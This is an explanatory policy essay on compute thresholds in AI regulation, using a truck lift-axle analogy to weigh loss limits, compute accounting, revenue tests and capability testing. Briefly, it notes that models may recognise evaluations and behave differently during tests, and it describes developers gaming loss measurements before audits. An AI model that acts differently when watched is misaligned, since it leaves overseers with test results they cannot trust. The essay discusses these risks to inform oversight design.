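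The same kind of computation can count as training or as inference. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues report that searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from the move took only about 10^11. They would count the search as training compute because the program learned from the results. When the finished program searches the same way during a match, the search is inference and doesn't count as training compute.

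Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute can usually make up for about 100 times less training compute. They caution that the experiments behind such estimates were run for other purposes. The exchange also has limits, because methods applied later seem to work well only on a model that has already had a good deal of pretraining.

Using more compute at inference can also be expensive. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. If training it took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, inference would use as much compute as training after 45 billion such answers. If each answer took 1,000 times as much compute, that would happen after 45 million answers, which a popular chatbot could produce very quickly. A company with millions of users would often do better to train a stronger model. Someone who needs only a few very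 good answers might accept the cost, and a few answers could be enough to do serious harm.

Adding all inference to the training total would not solve this. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a widely used system's inference can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude, so the total would mostly measure the model's popularity. The amount of inference used for a single answer or task is a better indicator of capability, but it isn't fixed for a given model, because the user or the company running the model can choose a different amount each time.

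Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds a reason the gap may be smaller than it looks. If reaching a dangerous level of ability takes a lot of inference, it may be possible only on large computing clusters, which governments can monitor more easily.

### After the weighing

Just as a driver can raise a lift axle after leaving the weigh station, a model can become more capable after its developer has counted its compute. If the original developer trains the model further, its compute total rises under both the EU and California rules, as if an officer had weighed the truck again. But the total stays the same if a company gives the model more compute for inference or connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a program that lets it work through long tasks on its own.

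Extra inference is the closest match to a lift axle. Someone can add or remove it in seconds, and the official figure is accurate but reflects only part of what the model can do. If a developer tested a model with little inference and no tools, and customers then used it with plenty of both, the tests would understate its ability, much as weighing a truck with its lift axle down understates the load on the drive axles when it is up.

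A driver who raises the axle on a loaded truck has a different motive from a company that offers more inference. The driver usually gains at the public's expense, while the company is giving its customers a better product. Developers openly advertise how much their models improve with more inference.

The comparison also fails for training itself. A driver can put the axle back down before the next scale, so an officer who arrives late may find it down. A developer can't remove training from a model for an inspection and restore it afterward, unless it shows the inspector a different model. The compute total only rises, and a regulator who arrives late can still examine the model.

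But the persistence that helps an inspector also makes the harm harder to stop. Lowering an axle immediately ends the extra wear, whereas a trained model remains available, and Barnett argues that it could be impossible to prove that a developer had deleted every copy. The parameters of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few. Weighing a truck late allows some extra road wear, but if a training run's computation is counted late, a dangerous model could already be out of anyone's control.

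### Is anyone doing this on purpose?

Erben, Kryś, Ansari, Barnett, Pistillo and their colleagues all discuss ways a developer could end up below a compute threshold, but none documents a developer that deliberately split or rearranged a training run to avoid one. Erben and colleagues found "currently no evidence" that combining models to hide compute would become common, and Kryś and colleagues were uncertain how likely anyone was to attempt compute structuring.

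These studies show that such changes are feasible and that thresholds give developers a reason to consider them. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, argues that a threshold encourages companies to get models under it without necessarily making them less dangerous. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of compute creates an incentive to comply with the wording while defeating the purpose. These are reasonable predictions about incentives, but they aren't observations of what developers have done.

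Evidence has also had little time to appear. Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2024, so the US order probably gave developers little to avoid before President Trump revoked it. About 20 models had passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by then, which suggests that their developers weren't trying hard to stay below it. But the EU duties didn't begin until August 2025, and a developer might behave differently now that the Commission can impose fines.

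The size of the incentive is also uncertain. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at around $100 million. Testing and paperwork may look cheap by comparison, especially if avoiding them means settling for a weaker model. A smaller company just below the EU threshold might have more reason to avoid them, as might a company that wanted to keep regulators from examining a particular model.

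A low count is weak evidence of evasion. A developer might stop at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP to avoid California's law, because it ran out of money, or because it found a better method. Anthropic kept most of its 2026 models below 10^26 FLOP but also asked for a lower threshold, which would be odd if it were trying to escape the rules.

A pattern across many models would be more revealing. If developers were avoiding the EU threshold, unusually many models would have totals just below 10^25 and unusually few would be just above it. Outsiders couldn't currently see such a pattern, because most developers keep their figures secret and the EU accepts estimates with a 30 percent margin of error. The Commission has a better chance of seeing it. Only providers above the threshold have to notify the Commission, but according to its *General FAQ*, it can also request technical documents on other general-purpose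 models, including details of the computing resources used to train them. Its information would still be incomplete, because some open-source models below the threshold are exempt.

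## Proposals for mending compute thresholds

Compute thresholds have two main problems. A given ability takes less compute every year as developers find better methods, and the count leaves out some of what makes a model capable. Critics and AI companies have proposed changing the threshold, adding other tests, or measuring something other than compute. Any new measure would also give developers a reason to keep it low, and they could find the equivalent of a lift axle, a way to do so without reducing the risk.

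### Lowering the threshold to 10^25

The simplest repair is to lower the threshold, much as Ontario cut the weight it allowed on older trailers. Anthropic recommended 10^25 FLOP for large developers in a policy framework it released in June 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, reports that Anthropic also called in the framework for governments to have the power to block risky models. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill, based on the framework, that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

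David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the next day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", although he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. On November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and argued that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

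Anthropic's framework partly addresses this by covering a company only if it passes a financial test as well as the compute threshold. The company must earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Huxiu's *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026), a critical Chinese analysis of the bill, counts only five companies that currently qualify: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. A startup with $40 million in revenue and a modest research budget would be exempt even if it trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

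Sacks's point about "eventually" still has some force. At the price that Pistillo and Villalobos give for large training runs, 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $10 million, which many startups could raise. As more companies exceed the compute threshold, small ones will be exempt mainly because of the financial threshold. A growing company that exceeds both would need a safety team, outside assessments and a reporting system, which the leading companies already have. Huxiu sees this as an advantage for Anthropic.

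Sacks's proposed threshold of 10^27 FLOP looks too high for at least one leading company, since Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of that threshold.

Safety advocates, by contrast, attacked the draft bill as too weak. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have had to show in federal court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The expected harm had to exceed $1 billion, or 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Huxiu points out that no publicly known AI incident would have met these conditions. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill, and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic then said it would revise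 the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

These critics objected to what the government could do once a model was over the threshold. Lowering the threshold brings more models under a law but doesn't make the law stronger.

### Moving the threshold over time

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many. They projected that the compute used for AI worldwide would grow about fourfold a year and assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go to training models for release. They then divided that compute among large and small models in the proportions they had found for 2017 to 2023.

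| Threshold (FLOP) | Released models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The forecast's ranges are wide, and its counts include models that no EU or US rule would cover, such as those available only in China. It also relies on a database of notable models, which leaves out many others, and on outside estimates of compute, which turned out too high for Anthropic's models. Still, it is clear enough that more models will pass the thresholds. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites a projection by Epoch AI of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

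Regular official review is one way to keep thresholds current. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend its thresholds for reasons such as more efficient algorithms and hardware, while California requires only a yearly reassessment. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to go further and have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it as technology changes.

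Ontario's road reform also came through a series of revisions, but they took more than a decade. An AI regulator would have to move much faster, because if efficiency improved sixfold a year, a threshold that was accurate when set would be six times too high a year later.

Reviewers would also have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation complains both that thresholds will cover too many harmless models and that they will miss capable ones trained efficiently. Raising the threshold fixes the first problem but worsens the second, and lowering it does the reverse.

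A relative threshold would keep the list of covered models short. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They expect it to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 35. The number stays steady because models in the top size class have tended to receive a fairly constant share of all training compute. When the total grows, those models get bigger, but there aren't many more of them.

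The drawback of this stability is that the rule gradually stops covering older abilities. Suppose the largest run so far took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is a tenth of that, 3 × 10^25. If the largest runs grow fourfold in a year, the threshold rises to 1.2 × 10^26. If training also becomes six times as efficient that year, another developer can match the old leading model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is less than half the new threshold, so the rule doesn't cover this developer, even though only the most closely watched company had the same ability a year earlier.

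No road authority sets its axle limit as a fraction of the heaviest truck's load, because the weight that cracks a pavement doesn't depend on what other trucks weigh. The case for a relative limit is stronger for AI. A model's hacking ability may do less harm two years later, once defenders have better models than the attackers. The argument seems weaker for biological weapons, since a better model elsewhere may not help people who have already been exposed.

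A relative threshold also depends on how much compute was used to train one model, a figure its developer would probably rather keep secret. If a single company trained a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would jump to 3 × 10^26 and exempt many of its competitors' models. Raising the threshold this way to escape the rule would be very expensive, but a company could also do it unintentionally.

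### Adding a second test

When road authorities added group and gross limits to the single-axle limit, each new limit caught trucks that the others missed. A revenue test, by contrast, usually only exempts companies. Under Anthropic's framework, for example, the rules cover a developer only if it meets both the compute threshold and a financial one. The table compares the two ways of combining tests for four invented companies, using thresholds of 10^25 FLOP and $500 million in AI revenue. For simplicity, it ignores research spending.

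| Company | Compute of largest model (FLOP) | AI revenue | Compute alone | Compute and revenue | Compute or revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | 8 × 10^25 | $10 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Startup | 2 × 10^25 | $40 million | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| Large, very efficient developer | 8 × 10^24 | $2 billion | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| App company using another firm's model | None | $600 million | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |

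Requiring both tests answers Sacks's objection about the startup but still leaves out the efficient developer. Requiring only one of the two covers the efficient developer but also the app company, which hasn't trained a model. A lawmaker could avoid that by applying the revenue test only to companies that train general-purpose models.

Revenue thresholds also have loopholes. A company might put a model in a separate business with few sales, or give it away. A small research group could also train a dangerous model before it had any customers, which is a reason to count research spending, as Anthropic does. But a group that needed very little compute might not spend much either.

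The EU's power to designate a model works more like an extra axle limit, since it can only add models to the list. Designation is a judgment, like a police officer's decision to stop a truck that looks overloaded, so a developer can't avoid it by adjusting one number. That makes it a good backstop for distilled models and models that rely heavily on inference. But the regulator has to notice the model and then find staff to assess it.

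Another approach is to count a company's total compute instead of the compute used in one training run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company keep a record of every job its chips run, including who started it and which model and data it used. The company would sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them.

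Dean and Larsen want these accounts as a way to slow AI development, not just to decide which developers have extra duties. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute used to improve capabilities from 66 percent to 20 percent and devotes a much larger share to serving customers. The same accounts could support a threshold on a company's total research compute. They would include failed experiments and the training of teacher models, which the EU leaves out of a new model's count. They also fit Kaplan's view that compute matters greatly to research even when no single run is very large.

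This proposal is the closest to a gross weight limit, because shifting work from one model to another doesn't change the total. But Dean and Larsen's auditor would have to decide whether a job was capabilities research, safety research or service to customers, whereas a truck can be weighed without asking what its load is for. Dean and Larsen list misclassification among the main ways to cheat, along with using chips outside the company's accounts.

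They argue that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to deceive. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 20 percent for capabilities might be using 26 percent, nearly a third more. That would still be far below the original 66 percent.

### Limiting pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure, perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), he published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors but thought shared standards were more urgent.

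His main idea was for developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Since loss falls as models improve, a limit would be a level that no developer would go below until developers' ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. They would then agree on the next limit. One possible milestone was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

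Pachocki expected new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, although he didn't know what they would be. That range corresponds to an average probability of about one-half for the correct next token, compared with about 0.42 for GPT-4.5. (These are geometric averages, which very low probabilities pull down sharply.)

Loss has the advantage of measuring a result, so it reflects improvements in pretraining methods even when the compute count stays low. Using it is somewhat like charging a truck for the road wear it causes instead of limiting its weight, though loss still doesn't measure harm itself.

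Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) collects early reactions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed common limits, and Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural basis for them. Another METR employee, speaking personally, was unsure perplexity was the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress had come from efficiency.

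Kaplan replied in December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. He wanted shared measures too, since he thought developers must not allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors, unless humans oversee it. But he pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, loss changed little between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed o1, o3 and nearly everything else that OpenAI released in that time.

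A loss limit could also change how developers train. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's concern that companies would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Kaplan's preliminary tests suggest that stronger pretraining can make a model behave better and that badly designed rewards can make it behave worse. If that holds up, a limit on pretraining would be like a rule that leads drivers to raise the lift axle, because it would shift work from the safer stage of training to the riskier one.

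Anthropic also warned that companies could use the waiting time to look for better training methods. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls the result an overhang, meaning progress that companies have made but not yet used. If methods improved sixfold during a one-year pause, a company could then use its usual amount of compute to train a model that would have needed six times as much before. Someone might also steal the new methods during the pause.

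A more technical problem is that different companies' losses per token aren't directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,040. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 2,000, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.52. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this difference, and several people connected with OpenAI replied that adjusting for it wasn't hard. Larsen and colleagues also think an independent body could easily create a shared set of test material.

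Gaming is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. Developers must keep loss above the limit, so the model would pass easily.

An auditor would quickly spot that trick, but a developer wouldn't need to go so far. If it trained a model to give one token in every thousand a probability of e^−100, those tokens would add 100 / 1,000, or 0.1, to the average loss. A model with a true loss of 0.65 would then appear to have a loss of about 0.75 and not to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. A little more training might undo the change after the measurement. This way of cheating on the new measures is the most like raising a lift axle, because the developer can alter the model for an official test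 and restore it afterwards.

Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible measures. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and sometimes train the model a little further to reveal abilities the developer had hidden. They acknowledge that some cases would be unclear, for instance if a company had a good reason to train for something other than predicting the next token.

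Despite these problems, Larsen and colleagues support a loss limit if an independent party enforces it. They expect it to slow progress and give the industry a standard it could improve. They would prefer limits that also restrict research into better methods, and Larsen helped write the rival proposal for company-wide compute accounts, but they still see loss limits as a possible part of a larger system. Pachocki himself had listed the neglect of later training among his proposal's difficulties.

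### Testing what a model can do

Capability tests measure the potential for harm more directly than compute thresholds do. A regulator could test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, or help a novice make a weapon, and apply stricter rules to any model that can. The results would reflect capabilities gained through reinforcement learning and distillation as well as pretraining.

Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Anthropic says it prefers capability tests, but criticizes the company for not naming a specific alternative to perplexity. Choosing a test is difficult because tests go out of date. Lorica notes that many benchmarks have become obsolete, while loss has remained useful.

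A capability test can also understate what a model will do with more inference or better tools. Testers can reduce this problem by giving the model ample inference and good tools, just as weighing a truck with its lift axle up shows the greatest load its drive axles might have to carry. But new tools may appear after the test, and more inference makes testing more expensive.

The model itself may behave differently during a test. Pachocki expects that as loss falls, models will become more aware of when they are being evaluated. A truck can't recognize a weigh station, so the driver has to decide to lower the axle. With AI, a test could give a misleading result even if an honest developer tried to run it properly.

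### California's recommendations

In November 2026 California published recommendations that rely less on deciding which models are at the frontier. According to the Governor of California, the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers should check companies during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.

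The recommendations also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Such a cap would limit what a company does with AI, whatever the compute count of the model it uses, so it might cover dangerous work inside the company before a new model exists.

Standards for everyone would close the gap below 10^26 FLOP, at least for the duties in the baseline. They resemble the EU's requirement for automatic lift axles, which governs how manufacturers build a truck and applies even when the truck is empty. They also strengthen Sacks's objection, because a small company would have no threshold to stay below. How serious that is depends on what the baseline requires. Reporting a model that breaks into someone else's computers would cost most companies little, but many might not be able to afford full independent testing of every model.

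Outside checks also have to be independent in practice, and two laws California recently passed could help. SB 813 creates a framework for organizations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity.

Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that LawAI and several safety groups support the recommendations. It reproduces material from the governor's office, so it isn't a good guide to how much opposition there might be. The recommendations are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027.

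### The case for keeping compute as a first filter

Under any of these proposals, regulators would still have to decide which models to examine first. No regulator could give a serious capability test to each of the million or more models on Hugging Face. By contrast, the top of Kumar and Manning's range for 2028 is 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, few enough that even the European Commission's small evaluation unit could sort through them and choose which to examine closely.

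Another advantage of compute, which Heim and Koessler stressed in 2024, is that a developer can estimate it before training. A developer can forecast pretraining loss too, but normally does so from the amount of compute it plans to use. A regulator that learns about a large training run in advance can ask about security and testing while the developer can still change its plans.

Outsiders can't easily check a compute figure, but checking the alternatives would take even more access. To verify a loss figure, Larsen and colleagues would let auditors read the training code and data. The accounts that Dean and Larsen propose would cover everything a company's chips do. For compute, records of chip use can at least show whether a company could have carried out a large training run.

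Defenders of compute thresholds use them only to pick out a manageable number of models that deserve attention, though critics often judge compute as if it had to measure risk by itself. A filter can be wrong about some models as long as closer tests, a financial test and a power like designation can correct its mistakes.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, raised the deeper objection that AI laws largely assumed larger pretraining runs would lead to more advanced models, just as there were signs that this approach might be reaching its limits and companies were turning to inference-time reasoning. Reasoning has since become far more important, but OpenAI's loss figures show that pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. Much of the recent progress has come from better methods, however, so a return to pretraining doesn't guarantee that the best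 models will have the highest compute counts.

Anthropic's disclosure is therefore a serious problem for a filter at 10^26, especially in California, where no regulator can designate a model that falls below it. It is a smaller problem for a filter at 10^25, which would probably catch most frontier models today. Whether it would catch the smallest ones is less certain, because Anthropic says many of its models took much less than 10^26.

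The defense weakens when a regulator tries to follow a particular ability over time. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, the compute needed for an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will fall in three years to near the level at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose. A filter set there would catch too many models for anyone to examine. Compute can help a regulator find the most capable models while few companies can train them. Once an ability is cheap to reproduce, rules to control it need another basis, such as standards for all developers or limits on how people use the models.
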